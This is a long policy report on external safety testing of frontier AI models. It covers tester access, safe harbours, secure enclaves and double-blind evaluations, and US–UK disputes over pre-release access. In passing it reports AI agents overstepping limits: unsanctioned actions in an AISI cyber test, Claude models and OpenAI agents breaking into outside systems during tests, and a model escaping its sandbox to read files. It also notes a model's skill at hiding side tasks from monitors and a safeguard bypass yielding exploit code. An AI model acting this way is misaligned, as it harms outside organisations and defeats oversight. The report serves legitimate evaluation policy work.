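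It had also rechecked old tests for misbehaviour it might have missed. It had scanned about 40,000 transcripts by the time of its technical report, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

The incident gives developers a good argument for checking a tester's security before handing over a model with its filters off. Hurel and colleagues had recommended such a check two months earlier, though to guard against thieves and careless staff. They mention misbehaviour by the model itself but chose to focus on risks that people cause, so their matrix has no column for what went wrong at AISI.

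Testers can reply that developers have had the same trouble. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test for which OpenAI was responsible, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during cyber tests. In each case, Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

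An outside partner had built the tests involved in all four of Anthropic's incidents, which counts against outsiders, but an outsider also helped to uncover one of the incidents. Anthropic found three of them in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed and found the fourth incident there, dating from January. They then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

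AISI published an embarrassing account of its own mistakes and said it intended to have METR review them. That makes it hard to believe AISI was staging a stunt, although the law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators wondered whether the summer's incidents were meant to show off how powerful the new models were. Other testers can also learn from AISI's account. If developers cut off any tester that reports a mistake, the next tester to make one may not report it.

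### Who chooses the tester and who approves the report

Testers complain that developers control too much of the process. A developer usually chooses who tests its model, decides what they will see and for how long, and may have the right to review what they publish. An evaluator that embarrasses one company may not be invited to test another's model. AISI faces the same risk because, although it doesn't need developers' money, it needs their goodwill to get access.

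Developers have good reasons for some of this control. They have to trust anyone they give access to an unreleased model, and few organisations have both the skill and the security to test it. Reviewing a report before publication lets a company remove a working attack or another customer's data, but it also lets the company remove a conclusion it doesn't like, and readers may never know.

METR's first review of Anthropic's August risk report suggests that a tester can stay critical even when the developer has a veto. But the public gets to see cases like this one, and can't count the reviews that developers blocked, the criticisms that testers softened to avoid a fight, or the evaluators that no company invited.

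Security measures can weaken independence too. Hurel and colleagues recommend logging testers' sessions and reviewing their patterns of questions. This would help detect theft, but it would also let the developer see which questions to prepare its next model for. As a compromise, a separate security team could review the logs and keep them from the people who train the models.

Company auditors have a similar conflict of interest, because the businesses they check also pay them. British company law partly addresses this by giving auditors a right to see the accounts and question staff, while model testers have only the rights in their contracts. A contract could at least limit the grounds for redaction and let the tester tell readers when a missing passage affects a conclusion, as METR has done.

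### Researchers who test without permission

Most researchers never negotiate a contract with the developer. They study released models through ordinary accounts, under the developer's terms of service. These terms commonly forbid customers from bypassing safeguards or asking for help with weapons, but a safety researcher may need to do these things to test a model. An automated filter cannot distinguish a researcher who sends hundreds of forbidden requests from an attacker.

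The company may then suspend the account, perhaps halfway through a study. It could also sue for breach of contract, and the tester might have broken laws against hacking. In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to gain unauthorised access to a computer's programs or data. It is hard to say whether that covers a paying customer who breaks the rules of an account, and few academics would want to be the test case. The risk of legal action may be enough for a cautious university to stop the research.

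A safe harbour is a promise not to penalise such researchers if they follow certain rules. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed one for AI in 2024, in a paper that Hurel and colleagues cite. Its legal part is a promise by the developer not to sue over good-faith research. Its technical part protects researchers' accounts from suspension, for example by letting an independent body approve the researchers in advance or hear their appeals. Many software companies already make similar promises to people who report security flaws.

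Developers object that a criminal can claim to be a researcher. A safe harbour can partly address this by making protection depend on what people do. It would cover somebody who reports a weakness privately, keeps the dangerous details secret and leaves other customers' data alone, but not somebody who sells the method. A company would still have to decide whether to block an account during the research, before it can know how the researcher will behave. Approving researchers in advance would help, but it would exclude people the approving body has never heard of.

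OpenAI does something similar for security researchers. Through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, launched in February 2026, it vets them and then gives them more permissive models for defensive work. The programme doesn't cover other kinds of testing.

Hurel and colleagues include safe-harbour provisions among their recommended contract terms, but these would protect only testers who already have an agreement with the developer. The testers most at risk of a ban are those without one. A safe harbour that covered them would let them keep testing publicly available models without fear of punishment from the developer, but even a generous one would not give them a helpful-only model or pre-release access.

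### The OpenAI dismissals

Outside testers also depend on employees' willingness to talk to them, and in October 2026 a dispute at OpenAI raised doubts about how freely employees can do so. The company had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. By 2 October, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) had cited reports that some material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

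OpenAI gave its account of why it had fired three safety researchers on 9 October, according to the Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). It called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say publicly which information was involved.

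The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which the company itself had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to make sure AI systems can still be monitored. According to a letter from the three, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

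Parts of both accounts could be true. An employee can have permission to speak to an evaluator and still share something that company policy forbids, especially if the policy is vague. Outsiders can't say who is right without knowing what the three shared and what OpenAI had told them they could share.

The researchers also wrote that they feared the company's messages about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement about safety. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors into the company. METR published a critical review of OpenAI's monitoring that same month, so the dispute had not ended its work there. But an evaluator can't easily tell when an employee has decided to leave something out. Written rules on what staff may tell a tester, and a named person who can approve unclear cases, would protect the company's secrets and make it safer for employees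 to answer questions.

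## How can a model be examined without being copied?

Researchers use the term structured access for controlled arrangements that let a tester do more with a model than a customer could, but less than its owner could. This addresses the developer's fear of theft, but a good arrangement also has to protect the tester's secrets.

The tester's main secret is usually the test questions. If the developer sees them, the questions may end up in the training data for its next model, on purpose or by accident, and that model's score will then partly measure memory. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in the training data of about half of 31 models. Questions about weapons or hacking can also be dangerous in themselves, especially if a government has based them on secret intelligence.

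Knowing how a test works can help a developer cheat, even if it hasn't seen the questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives the example of Volkswagen, which sold cars with software that recognised the official emissions test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel. On the road, the software made the emission controls less effective. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model throughout.

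Bucknall and colleagues define the problem with sets. Let P be what each side wants to keep private and R what it requires from the other, with M for the model's owner and E for the evaluator. The two sides have a mutual privacy problem if both of these overlaps contain something:

P_M ∩ R_E and P_E ∩ R_M

Activations can fall into the first overlap, since the tester may need them and the developer wants to hide them. The second, less obvious overlap arises because the developer wants to check that the tester is following the agreed rules. The easiest way to do that is to watch the tests, which can reveal the questions even though the developer has no real need to read them.

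### Approved queries through an extended API

The simplest design leaves the model on the developer's computers and extends the API so that testers can study the model's inner workings. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model's activations reveal when it is lying. The tester writes a program that feeds the model 500 true and false statements, trains a probe on the activations and calculates how often the probe is right. The developer reads and approves the program, runs it and sends back only the percentage, so the tester never sees the model's weights or raw activations.

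Researchers have used similar tools outside AI testing. In 2023 OpenMined, which builds privacy software, worked with the French video platform Dailymotion to let outsiders study private data about which videos people were shown. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes this as the first use of such an integrated tool for outside research on social media.

The design protects the developer much better than the tester. The developer has to read the tester's program before approving it, and the tester's questions pass through the developer's computers. Some companies promise certain customers not to record what passes through the API, but Bucknall and colleagues could not establish whether outside testers get that promise or whether anyone could check that a company keeps it. The creators of ARC-AGI, a test of reasoning, therefore ran OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private"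 set of questions and held back the fully secret set. The tester also has to trust that the developer ran the program on the right model.

The developer also takes some risk. Log-probabilities, for instance, can reveal the width of a model's internal layers, which is a clue to its size. Bucknall and colleagues think contracts could address this risk, perhaps along with software that detects the systematic questioning needed to extract such information.

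### Work on the developer's premises

A developer can instead invite the tester to work on site, using the company's computers. The company supplies the model and staff to help, and the tester brings questions, code and expertise. The tester can take away only the notes and results the company has agreed to release. Charnock and colleagues list precautions that are routine in other industries, including background checks, escorts, supervised rooms for reading documents and a ban on wireless connections for outside devices.

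This design suits exploratory work better than any other in which the company keeps the weights. A tester who notices something odd can follow it up within minutes and ask an engineer what it means. The six METR staff with access to Anthropic's internal systems had much of this freedom.

Testers lose independence because the company can watch everything they try. But a company that knows the testers' method can also help improve the test. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying, after an early audit by the group that became METR, that it could have helped the auditors more if it had known more about their approach. They would rather give testers extra information about the model and accept that testers will sometimes rediscover what the company already knew.

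Working inside a company also takes up a lot of its staff's time, so a developer is unlikely to invite many testers.

### A copy in a government facility

A government could instead ask the developer to send the weights, and the software needed to run them, to a secure state data centre. The government would supply the computers, the questions and staff with security clearance. Only a report would leave the data centre. The developer would never see the questions, which would be attractive for a test based on intelligence about real weapons programmes.

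It would also create the second copy of the weights that the other designs avoid. A facility holding several developers' models would be an obvious target for foreign spies. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly designed legal duty to allow outside testing could seriously compromise the security of models. The government would also need enough computing power to run each new model, and engineers to get the developer's software working on different machines.

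Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received an unencrypted copy of a frontier model's weights in order to keep a test secret. The AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cyber test in July 2026 in what it calls its own research environment, but that is different from hosting a model, because an agent's commands can run on AISI's machines while the weights stay with the developer. Even so, AISI's security team took three days from the agents' first unsanctioned action to notice a problem, so a developer could reasonably ask how quickly AISI would detect the theft of model weights.

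Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary that could see both sides' secrets and tell each side only what it needs to know. This would require no new technology, but the developer would have to give up some control and both sides would have to trust the same organisation.

### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is meant to do the intermediary's job with hardware. Ordinary encryption protects data stored on a disk or sent over a network, but a computer normally has to decrypt the data to use it, and whoever runs the computer can then, in principle, read it. An enclave also encrypts data while it is in use. The chip creates a new key each time the enclave starts, encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with it, and destroys the key when the enclave stops. Anyone who removed the memory and read it would find only scrambled data.

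The developer and tester also need to know what the enclave will do with their secrets. They can check this through remote attestation, which proves what code is running on a distant machine. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer then publishes a certificate that anyone can use to check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

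As the enclave loads each layer of software, it calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that comes out completely different if even one character of the software changes. The chip then signs a statement, which in simplified form is:

attestation = Sign(hashes of the software, the tester's random number, the enclave's public key)

The random number shows that the statement is not a recording of an old one. The tester checks the signature and compares the hashes with the expected ones. If the software is open source and every build produces an identical file, the tester can build a copy and calculate the expected hashes independently. The tester encrypts the questions only after these checks, using the enclave's public key so that no other machine can read them.

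Attestation proves which program is running, not that the program is harmless, so both sides must approve the program, including what it will release and to whom. In the textbook example, two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They both inspect a short program that compares two numbers, reports who is richer and deletes everything. They enter their balances only after attestation confirms that the enclave is running that program.

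An AI test is harder because the code itself may contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. The approved functions are basic operations, such as adding two grids of numbers, that cannot send data out of the enclave.

### The pilot by AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined

OpenMined tested an enclave in 2024 with staff from AISI and Anthropic, in a pilot that the UK government later cited in its assurance roadmap. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, explains that the pilot used public substitutes for confidential material. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old OpenAI model that anyone can download, in place of one of its own models. AISI supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, in place of a confidential test.

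The enclave ran in Microsoft's cloud on an Nvidia H100, a GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI models). A researcher wrote the test code using mock versions of the model and questions, which had the same format as the originals but invented contents. AISI and Anthropic each reviewed and approved the code. The enclave then received the model and questions over encrypted connections, ran the test, sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

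The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds, about 4% of the total. People spent the rest of the time working out the computation and approving it.

The pilot showed that two organisations could agree on a joint test and run it on this hardware, but not that either would trust the hardware with something valuable. The researcher could see GPT-2's full architecture, which a company would want to hide in a commercial model, and five questions are too few to show how the system would perform in a real test. Participants also found the process too technical and wanted something as simple as the padlock icon that marks a secure website. OpenMined later acknowledged in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the pilot had not reached its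 central goal of protecting two organisations' real secrets.

### One test from loading to report

In 2026, Google let outsiders test a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in an enclave. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the trial on 27 August. Singapore's AI safety institute ran one test, using its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, ran another with questions from AILuminate, a safety test made by the industry group MLCommons. These questions covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had processed them before.

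Trask and colleagues set out the procedure, which for AVERI's test goes roughly like this:

1. Google gathers the weights and the code that runs the model, while AVERI gathers its questions and any code of its own.
2. One side starts an enclave on Google's cloud and pays for it. This gives that side one extra power, to switch the enclave off.
3. Both sides ask the enclave for an attestation and check it.
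4. If their code has to fit together closely, each side uploads a mock version of its material for the other to practise on.
5. Google sends in the weights and AVERI sends in the questions, over separate encrypted connections.
6. Each side reviews the other's code, with the secret parts blacked out, and approves the test.
7. The enclave puts the questions to Gemini and releases the encrypted answers to AVERI.

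AVERI's staff then decrypted the answers and judged them. Google never saw the questions or the answers, and AVERI never saw the weights.

This test involved real secrets, but AVERI still had to trust Google more than the phrase "double-blind" suggests. Removing all of Google's private functions from the code would have taken too much engineering work, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect everything that handled its questions. AVERI also relied on Google's own services to sign and verify the attestation. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't collude, but here the cloud provider was also the company under test.

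The trial should still have made AVERI's questions much less likely to enter Google's training data by accident. Trask and colleagues report no scores, so the trial provides evidence about the procedure, not about Gemini's safety.

### Cost and scale

Each enclave trial ran on a single H100 chip, and both teams put the loss of computing performance at under 5%. Neither team measured the loss on a large model. Trask and colleagues took the figure from a 2023 blog post by Nvidia, which makes the chip.

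Frontier models don't fit on one chip. The H100 chips Google used have 80 gigabytes of memory each. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, needs 1,000 gigabytes, or at least 13 of these chips before allowing for working memory. The enclave would have to cover all of them and encrypt the connections between them. An observer might still learn something about the model from the timing of messages between chips, a problem the 2024 pilot team left for future research.

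Costs can be far higher on other hardware. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) tested a small Llama model in an Amazon enclave that could not use a GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the 12 cents it cost on a GPU without an enclave. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches a comparison with ordinary processors without an enclave.) The model produced fewer than two tokens a second. At that speed, it would take about 20 months to reach 100 million tokens, AISI's limit for one attempt at its simulated attack on a company network.

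Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version using GPUs could cut the overhead to about five times. That is still far above 5%, and somebody needs to measure the actual overhead on a frontier-sized model.

### Attacks on the chip and trust in its maker

Researchers have broken enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues cite attacks published between 2021 and 2025 that extracted secrets from patterns in the encrypted memory, interrupted the processor at chosen moments, or caused it to misidentify where its data was stored. When a manufacturer fixes a flaw, testers can use attestation to reject any machine without the fix, but this doesn't help against a flaw that only the attacker knows about.

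Whoever controls the machine can generally attack an enclave more easily, so it matters who hosts it. In the Gemini trial, Google owned the machine, so a flaw in the chip would mainly have put AVERI's questions at risk. If AISI hosted an enclave, the developer's weights would be more exposed. A developer would therefore probably prefer to host it, while the tester would prefer a third company with no stake in the result.

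Both sides also have to trust the manufacturer. Outsiders can't rebuild the lowest layers of a chip's software, because AMD and Intel keep the code secret. If the chip's secret numbers leaked, an impostor could forge attestations. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on enclaves from several makers, so that people can choose which result to believe. But each enclave needs the weights and the questions, so one compromised enclave could leak them.

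Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust a chip maker. They prove mathematically that somebody ran a computation correctly, without revealing the secret inputs. But Schnabl and colleagues say that using them to verify a model's answers is orders of magnitude slower.

### Exploratory research and dishonest testers

Enclaves work better for a fixed list of questions than for open-ended research. A red team reads each answer before choosing its next attack, and a researcher studying activations may not know what to look for until they see something unusual. If both sides have to approve every new program and each approval takes half an hour, 16 changes will take up a working day. Charnock and colleagues add that everyone involved has to be online at the same time.

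The two sides could instead approve an interactive program that lets the tester send any prompt. That would make red-teaming practical, but the developer would know much less in advance about what might come out of the enclave.

Secrecy also makes it harder to catch a dishonest tester. A developer that runs an API can notice when somebody strays from the agreed test, but it can't if an enclave hides the prompts. A tester with a helpful-only model could ask for instructions for making a weapon without the developer knowing. Hurel and colleagues recommend logging testers' sessions, but a log that the developer could read would defeat the purpose of a double-blind test. The developer could insist on an automatic filter inside the enclave or admit only testers it has vetted. Otherwise, enclaves would be safer for testing models that still have their safeguards.

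### Is the tested model the one later released?

A test is of little use if the developer releases a different model from the one tested. The developer may have innocently made a late adjustment, but it could also submit a cautious version for testing and sell a more capable one. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving every version an arbitrary identification number, which would reveal nothing about how the model works. This would prevent honest mix-ups, though a company could still put the same number on two models.

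A hash of the weights is much harder to fake. In the system that Schnabl and colleagues designed, the enclave calculates hashes of the model (M), the audit code (AC) and the audit data (AD), and signs a statement that links them to the result (R):

M, AC, AD → R

The enclave publishes this statement in a public log. After release, the developer runs the model for customers in another enclave, which recalculates the model's hash and stops if it doesn't match the log. Each answer comes with a signed statement that it came from the audited model, which the customer can check without seeing the weights.

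The check could be inconvenient because changing a single weight produces a new hash, so it cannot distinguish a minor correction from a completely different model. Developers would need rules about which updates require a full new test. A hash of the weights also does not cover filters, standing instructions or tools, which can change a product's behaviour while the weights stay the same. The developer would have to serve all its customers from enclaves, so cost would matter much more than it does for a single test.

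Schnabl and colleagues also allow a developer to test a compressed copy when the full model won't fit in the enclave. The enclave can prove that the copy came from the full model, but not that the two behave alike. In their experiment, a compressed Llama model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for a version with more precise weights. A test of the compressed copy could therefore miss a dangerous ability in the full model.

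The British government is interested in the same technology, mainly to prevent theft. On 29 January 2026, DSIT, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre published a call for information, *Secure AI infrastructure*, as part of a joint research programme. They asked companies and researchers about eight areas, including attestation, enclaves that better resist attack, and ways to confirm that a system is running exactly the approved weights. They also asked how mature each method was, what it would cost, and what evidence would give people confidence in it.

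The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that promotes enclaves, replied a day before the deadline of 28 February. Its *Response to Call for Information* (2026) urged the British government to look beyond defences around the edge of a network. The government offered no funding or contracts in its call, but said the replies would help shape technical pilots in the near term. It does not appear to have published the results of any pilot since. In the United States, NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, is working with OpenMined on tests that protect both developers and the owners of sensitive data, and plans to use the findings in voluntary standards.

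## Who decides whether Britain may test an American model?

None of these technical arrangements helps if the developer's government objects to the test. Most of the companies whose models AISI wants to examine are American, and AISI examines those models by voluntary agreement. During 2026 the US government became more involved in deciding who could see new models and when. In September, news broke that it had asked two of the companies not to share their new models with Britain.

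### CAISI's agreements with five companies

AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, also tests models by agreement with their developers. Its first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced further agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

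According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can test models before and after release, and developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other parts of the government can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models. NIST says the agreements also help the government understand "the state of international AI competition".

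CAISI's access resembles AISI's and has some of the same weaknesses. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, points out that the 2024 agreements didn't provide for public transparency about the tests and didn't include every frontier company.

### The executive order of 2 June

On 2 June, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order that gave the US government another way to see new models early. Under the order, agencies must develop a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American military networks, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

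The order also gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for these models. Under the framework, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model is covered
- give the government access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners

The order says this section does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for new models.

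The order doesn't forbid a developer to share a model with AISI, but it gives the US government access first and a say in who gets access next. If AISI counts as a trusted partner, it may have to wait up to 30 days; otherwise, the order doesn't specify when the developer can show it the model.

The wait matters because AISI's findings are most useful before release. If a developer gave the US government the full 30 days, then gave AISI the 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues propose as a minimum, it would have to hold back a nearly finished model for about eight weeks. A company in a hurry would probably shorten AISI's testing period. The two governments could save time by testing in parallel, but not if the US government insists on testing first.

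The White House finished the framework by its August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, while America's allies were still waiting to see the rules, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through the framework with leading AI companies. The companies at the meeting agreed to it, but the public would not get to see it, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026).

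People who attended briefings disclosed some of the framework's contents. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but clearly defines neither term. During the 30-day review, the models would stay in high-security environments with limits on which employees could use them. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, which would leave less time for anyone testing afterwards. Axios found it unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner.

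### The June directive

On 12 June, ten days after the Trump administration signed a voluntary scheme, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, according to RUSI. The order applied inside and outside the United States, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had released the two models on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5 went to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and fixing security flaws.

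The directive was an export control, which restricts sending sensitive technology abroad. American export rules can also apply when a company shares technology with a foreigner in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted such decisions to follow a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

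The concern came from researchers at Amazon, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). They had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that several older models could do the same. It still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. This account is mostly Anthropic's, and outsiders can't check it against the government's evidence.

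On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. OpenAI had faced a milder restriction. The German broadcaster DW reported that the company was also asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

AISI's British staff are foreign nationals, so the directive's wording covered them too. AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Anthropic cited that work in its defence, but this did not prevent the shutdown. AISI had access to Mythos 5 by 25 July, when agents in its cyber test took their first unsanctioned action.

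In the post announcing the end of the controls, Anthropic promised the US government expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, plus staff and computing power for testing. The post included no similar promise to Britain, though Anthropic hoped the arrangement might become a template for international coordination. RUSI drew a harsher lesson from the episode, that "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded".

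### Claude Mythos 5.1

On 1 September Anthropic released another pair of models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) explains that they are again one model with two levels of safeguards, and that Mythos 5.1 is available only through programmes for trusted users. AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before release.

About a week later the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to submit the model. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* called it the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, and reported that British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review frontier models.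 At this stage it looked like Anthropic's own decision, and the company had not explained it.

A Cabinet Office spokesperson tried to ease concerns, telling ITPro that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release "only last week".

AISI had good reasons to want access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the new pair had the strongest cyber abilities of any models the company had released. Mythos 5.1 was also among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning and at completing side tasks undetected, which Anthropic took as weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor.

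Other outsiders did test Mythos 5.1. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from automated AI research was low. Another testing partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it, which Anthropic rated as a minor incident. AISI could have examined Fable 5.1 as an ordinary customer after launch. Fable 5.1 has the same weights as Mythos 5.1, but its extra safeguards would have blocked some of the cyber and biology tasks that AISI most wants to measure.

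### The White House request

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them (summarised in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

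A senior American official told Politico that the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models. The official added that the developers were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". It's hard to tell whether that was true. AISI had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch and GPT-6 Astra before its public release, but the US government may have gone first both times. The public accounts don't say when each government received the models.

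Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request. The company had said at launch that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", and that it was working with the US government to add more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that AISI did not have access to Anthropic's model.

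The request came from the White House, and CAISI's long partnership with AISI did not prevent it. CAISI, a testing body in the Commerce Department, was Britain's closest working partner but did not have the final say.

### The reversal

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request. American developers could again give AISI early access without upsetting the White House, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. Reuters saw a softer American position on international safety work. Two days earlier, Trump's new AI task force had said developers must report security incidents involving their models.

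Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, confirmed on 12 October that AISI would keep testing the most powerful models before release. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) cites a Telegraph report that Narayan had lobbied for the change. Narayan said Britain had worked closely with the United States, and that a recent summit with King Charles had brought ministers and technology executives together.

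He was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but less sure how long this would last. He told Bloomberg that when a country relies on someone else's technology, "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of ...". He was right to be cautious, because an administration that changed its policy within weeks could change it back as quickly, and the reports of the reversal mention no written guarantee.

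The interruption is usually said to have lasted 17 days, counted from Politico's report to the Telegraph's. It may have been longer, since the White House must have made its request before Politico heard of it. Narayan's announcement came 41 days after the launch of Mythos 5.1, too late to give AISI the pre-release test it had missed.

AISI's testing of Gemini 4 Argon, which Narayan mentioned in his speech, is weak evidence that the problem is over, because the reported request named OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google. A system card or an AISI post showing that AISI had received the next Mythos model before launch would be stronger evidence. The October announcements don't establish that AISI had received it by then.

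### Why did Washington and Anthropic hold back?

Securing American systems first is a reasonable aim for a model like Mythos 5.1. A model that is very good at finding software flaws can find them in American government systems, and whoever has it first gets a head start. The June executive order also set up a clearinghouse to find vulnerabilities and coordinate their repair. This could explain why private American organisations received Mythos 5.1 before an allied government did, if they were using it to repair their own systems.

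The argument is weaker for AISI, which wants to measure a model and doesn't need a copy of the weights. Anthropic had also released Fable 5.1 to the public on the same day. According to Anthropic's system card, even that version will look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user. Keeping Mythos 5.1 from AISI therefore did little to stop foreigners from searching for flaws in American software. US officials could have cited AISI's July incident with Mythos 5, but the reported explanation did not mention it.

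Commercial caution probably explains some of Anthropic's behaviour. In June the company had lost every user of its two newest models for more than two weeks. The US government had also designated it a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military and surveillance uses of its models. RUSI argues that a company in this position has little leverage to refuse a voluntary request, and that giving the government early access may help a company win contracts.

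But fear of Washington doesn't explain why the White House made the request, even if it explains why Anthropic complied. The date of the request isn't public, so Anthropic may have been following instructions when it launched Mythos 5.1, or it may have held the model back because it expected the White House to object.

National advantage is another possible motive, and British officials suspected it from the start. The official's explanation to Politico, "Because they're American companies", concerns ownership rather than security. The executive order includes the phrases "America First cybersecurity effort" and "our global AI dominance". A government that sees a model first also learns what its rivals will soon be able to do and what its allies don't yet know. But if the White House mainly wanted to keep this knowledge to itself, it is odd that it gave way so soon after the request became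 public.

The most likely explanation is that the US government wanted access first, largely for security reasons, and hadn't decided when its allies would get it. The uncertainty in August over whether foreign governments could be trusted partners supports this. This is a judgement from incomplete evidence, since neither the framework nor the request is public.

### The warnings to Parliament

In early July, two months before the release of Mythos 5.1, researchers told MPs that Britain could not rely on continued access to the most advanced AI, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). The school gives the June export controls as an example of how quickly access can change.

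The researchers were also worried about computing power. They estimated that Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1% of the world total. Foreign cloud companies own and operate most of the remaining capacity in Britain. One of the researchers, Amro Awad, warned that if those companies or their governments restricted access, the servers in British data centres could become unusable.

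The next day, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published a report with a similar message. According to the Oxford Martin School, the committee warned that even friendly countries might stop supplying Britain with technology, and wanted a clearer strategy on technology sovereignty.

The Oxford researchers proposed that Britain take control of the computing infrastructure needed for critical national functions. They also proposed that it develop advanced AI with other middle powers, such as Canada, France, Japan and South Korea, in a consortium modelled on the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus. RUSI reports that a group of private companies, including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK, plans to design a "fully sovereign" British frontier model.

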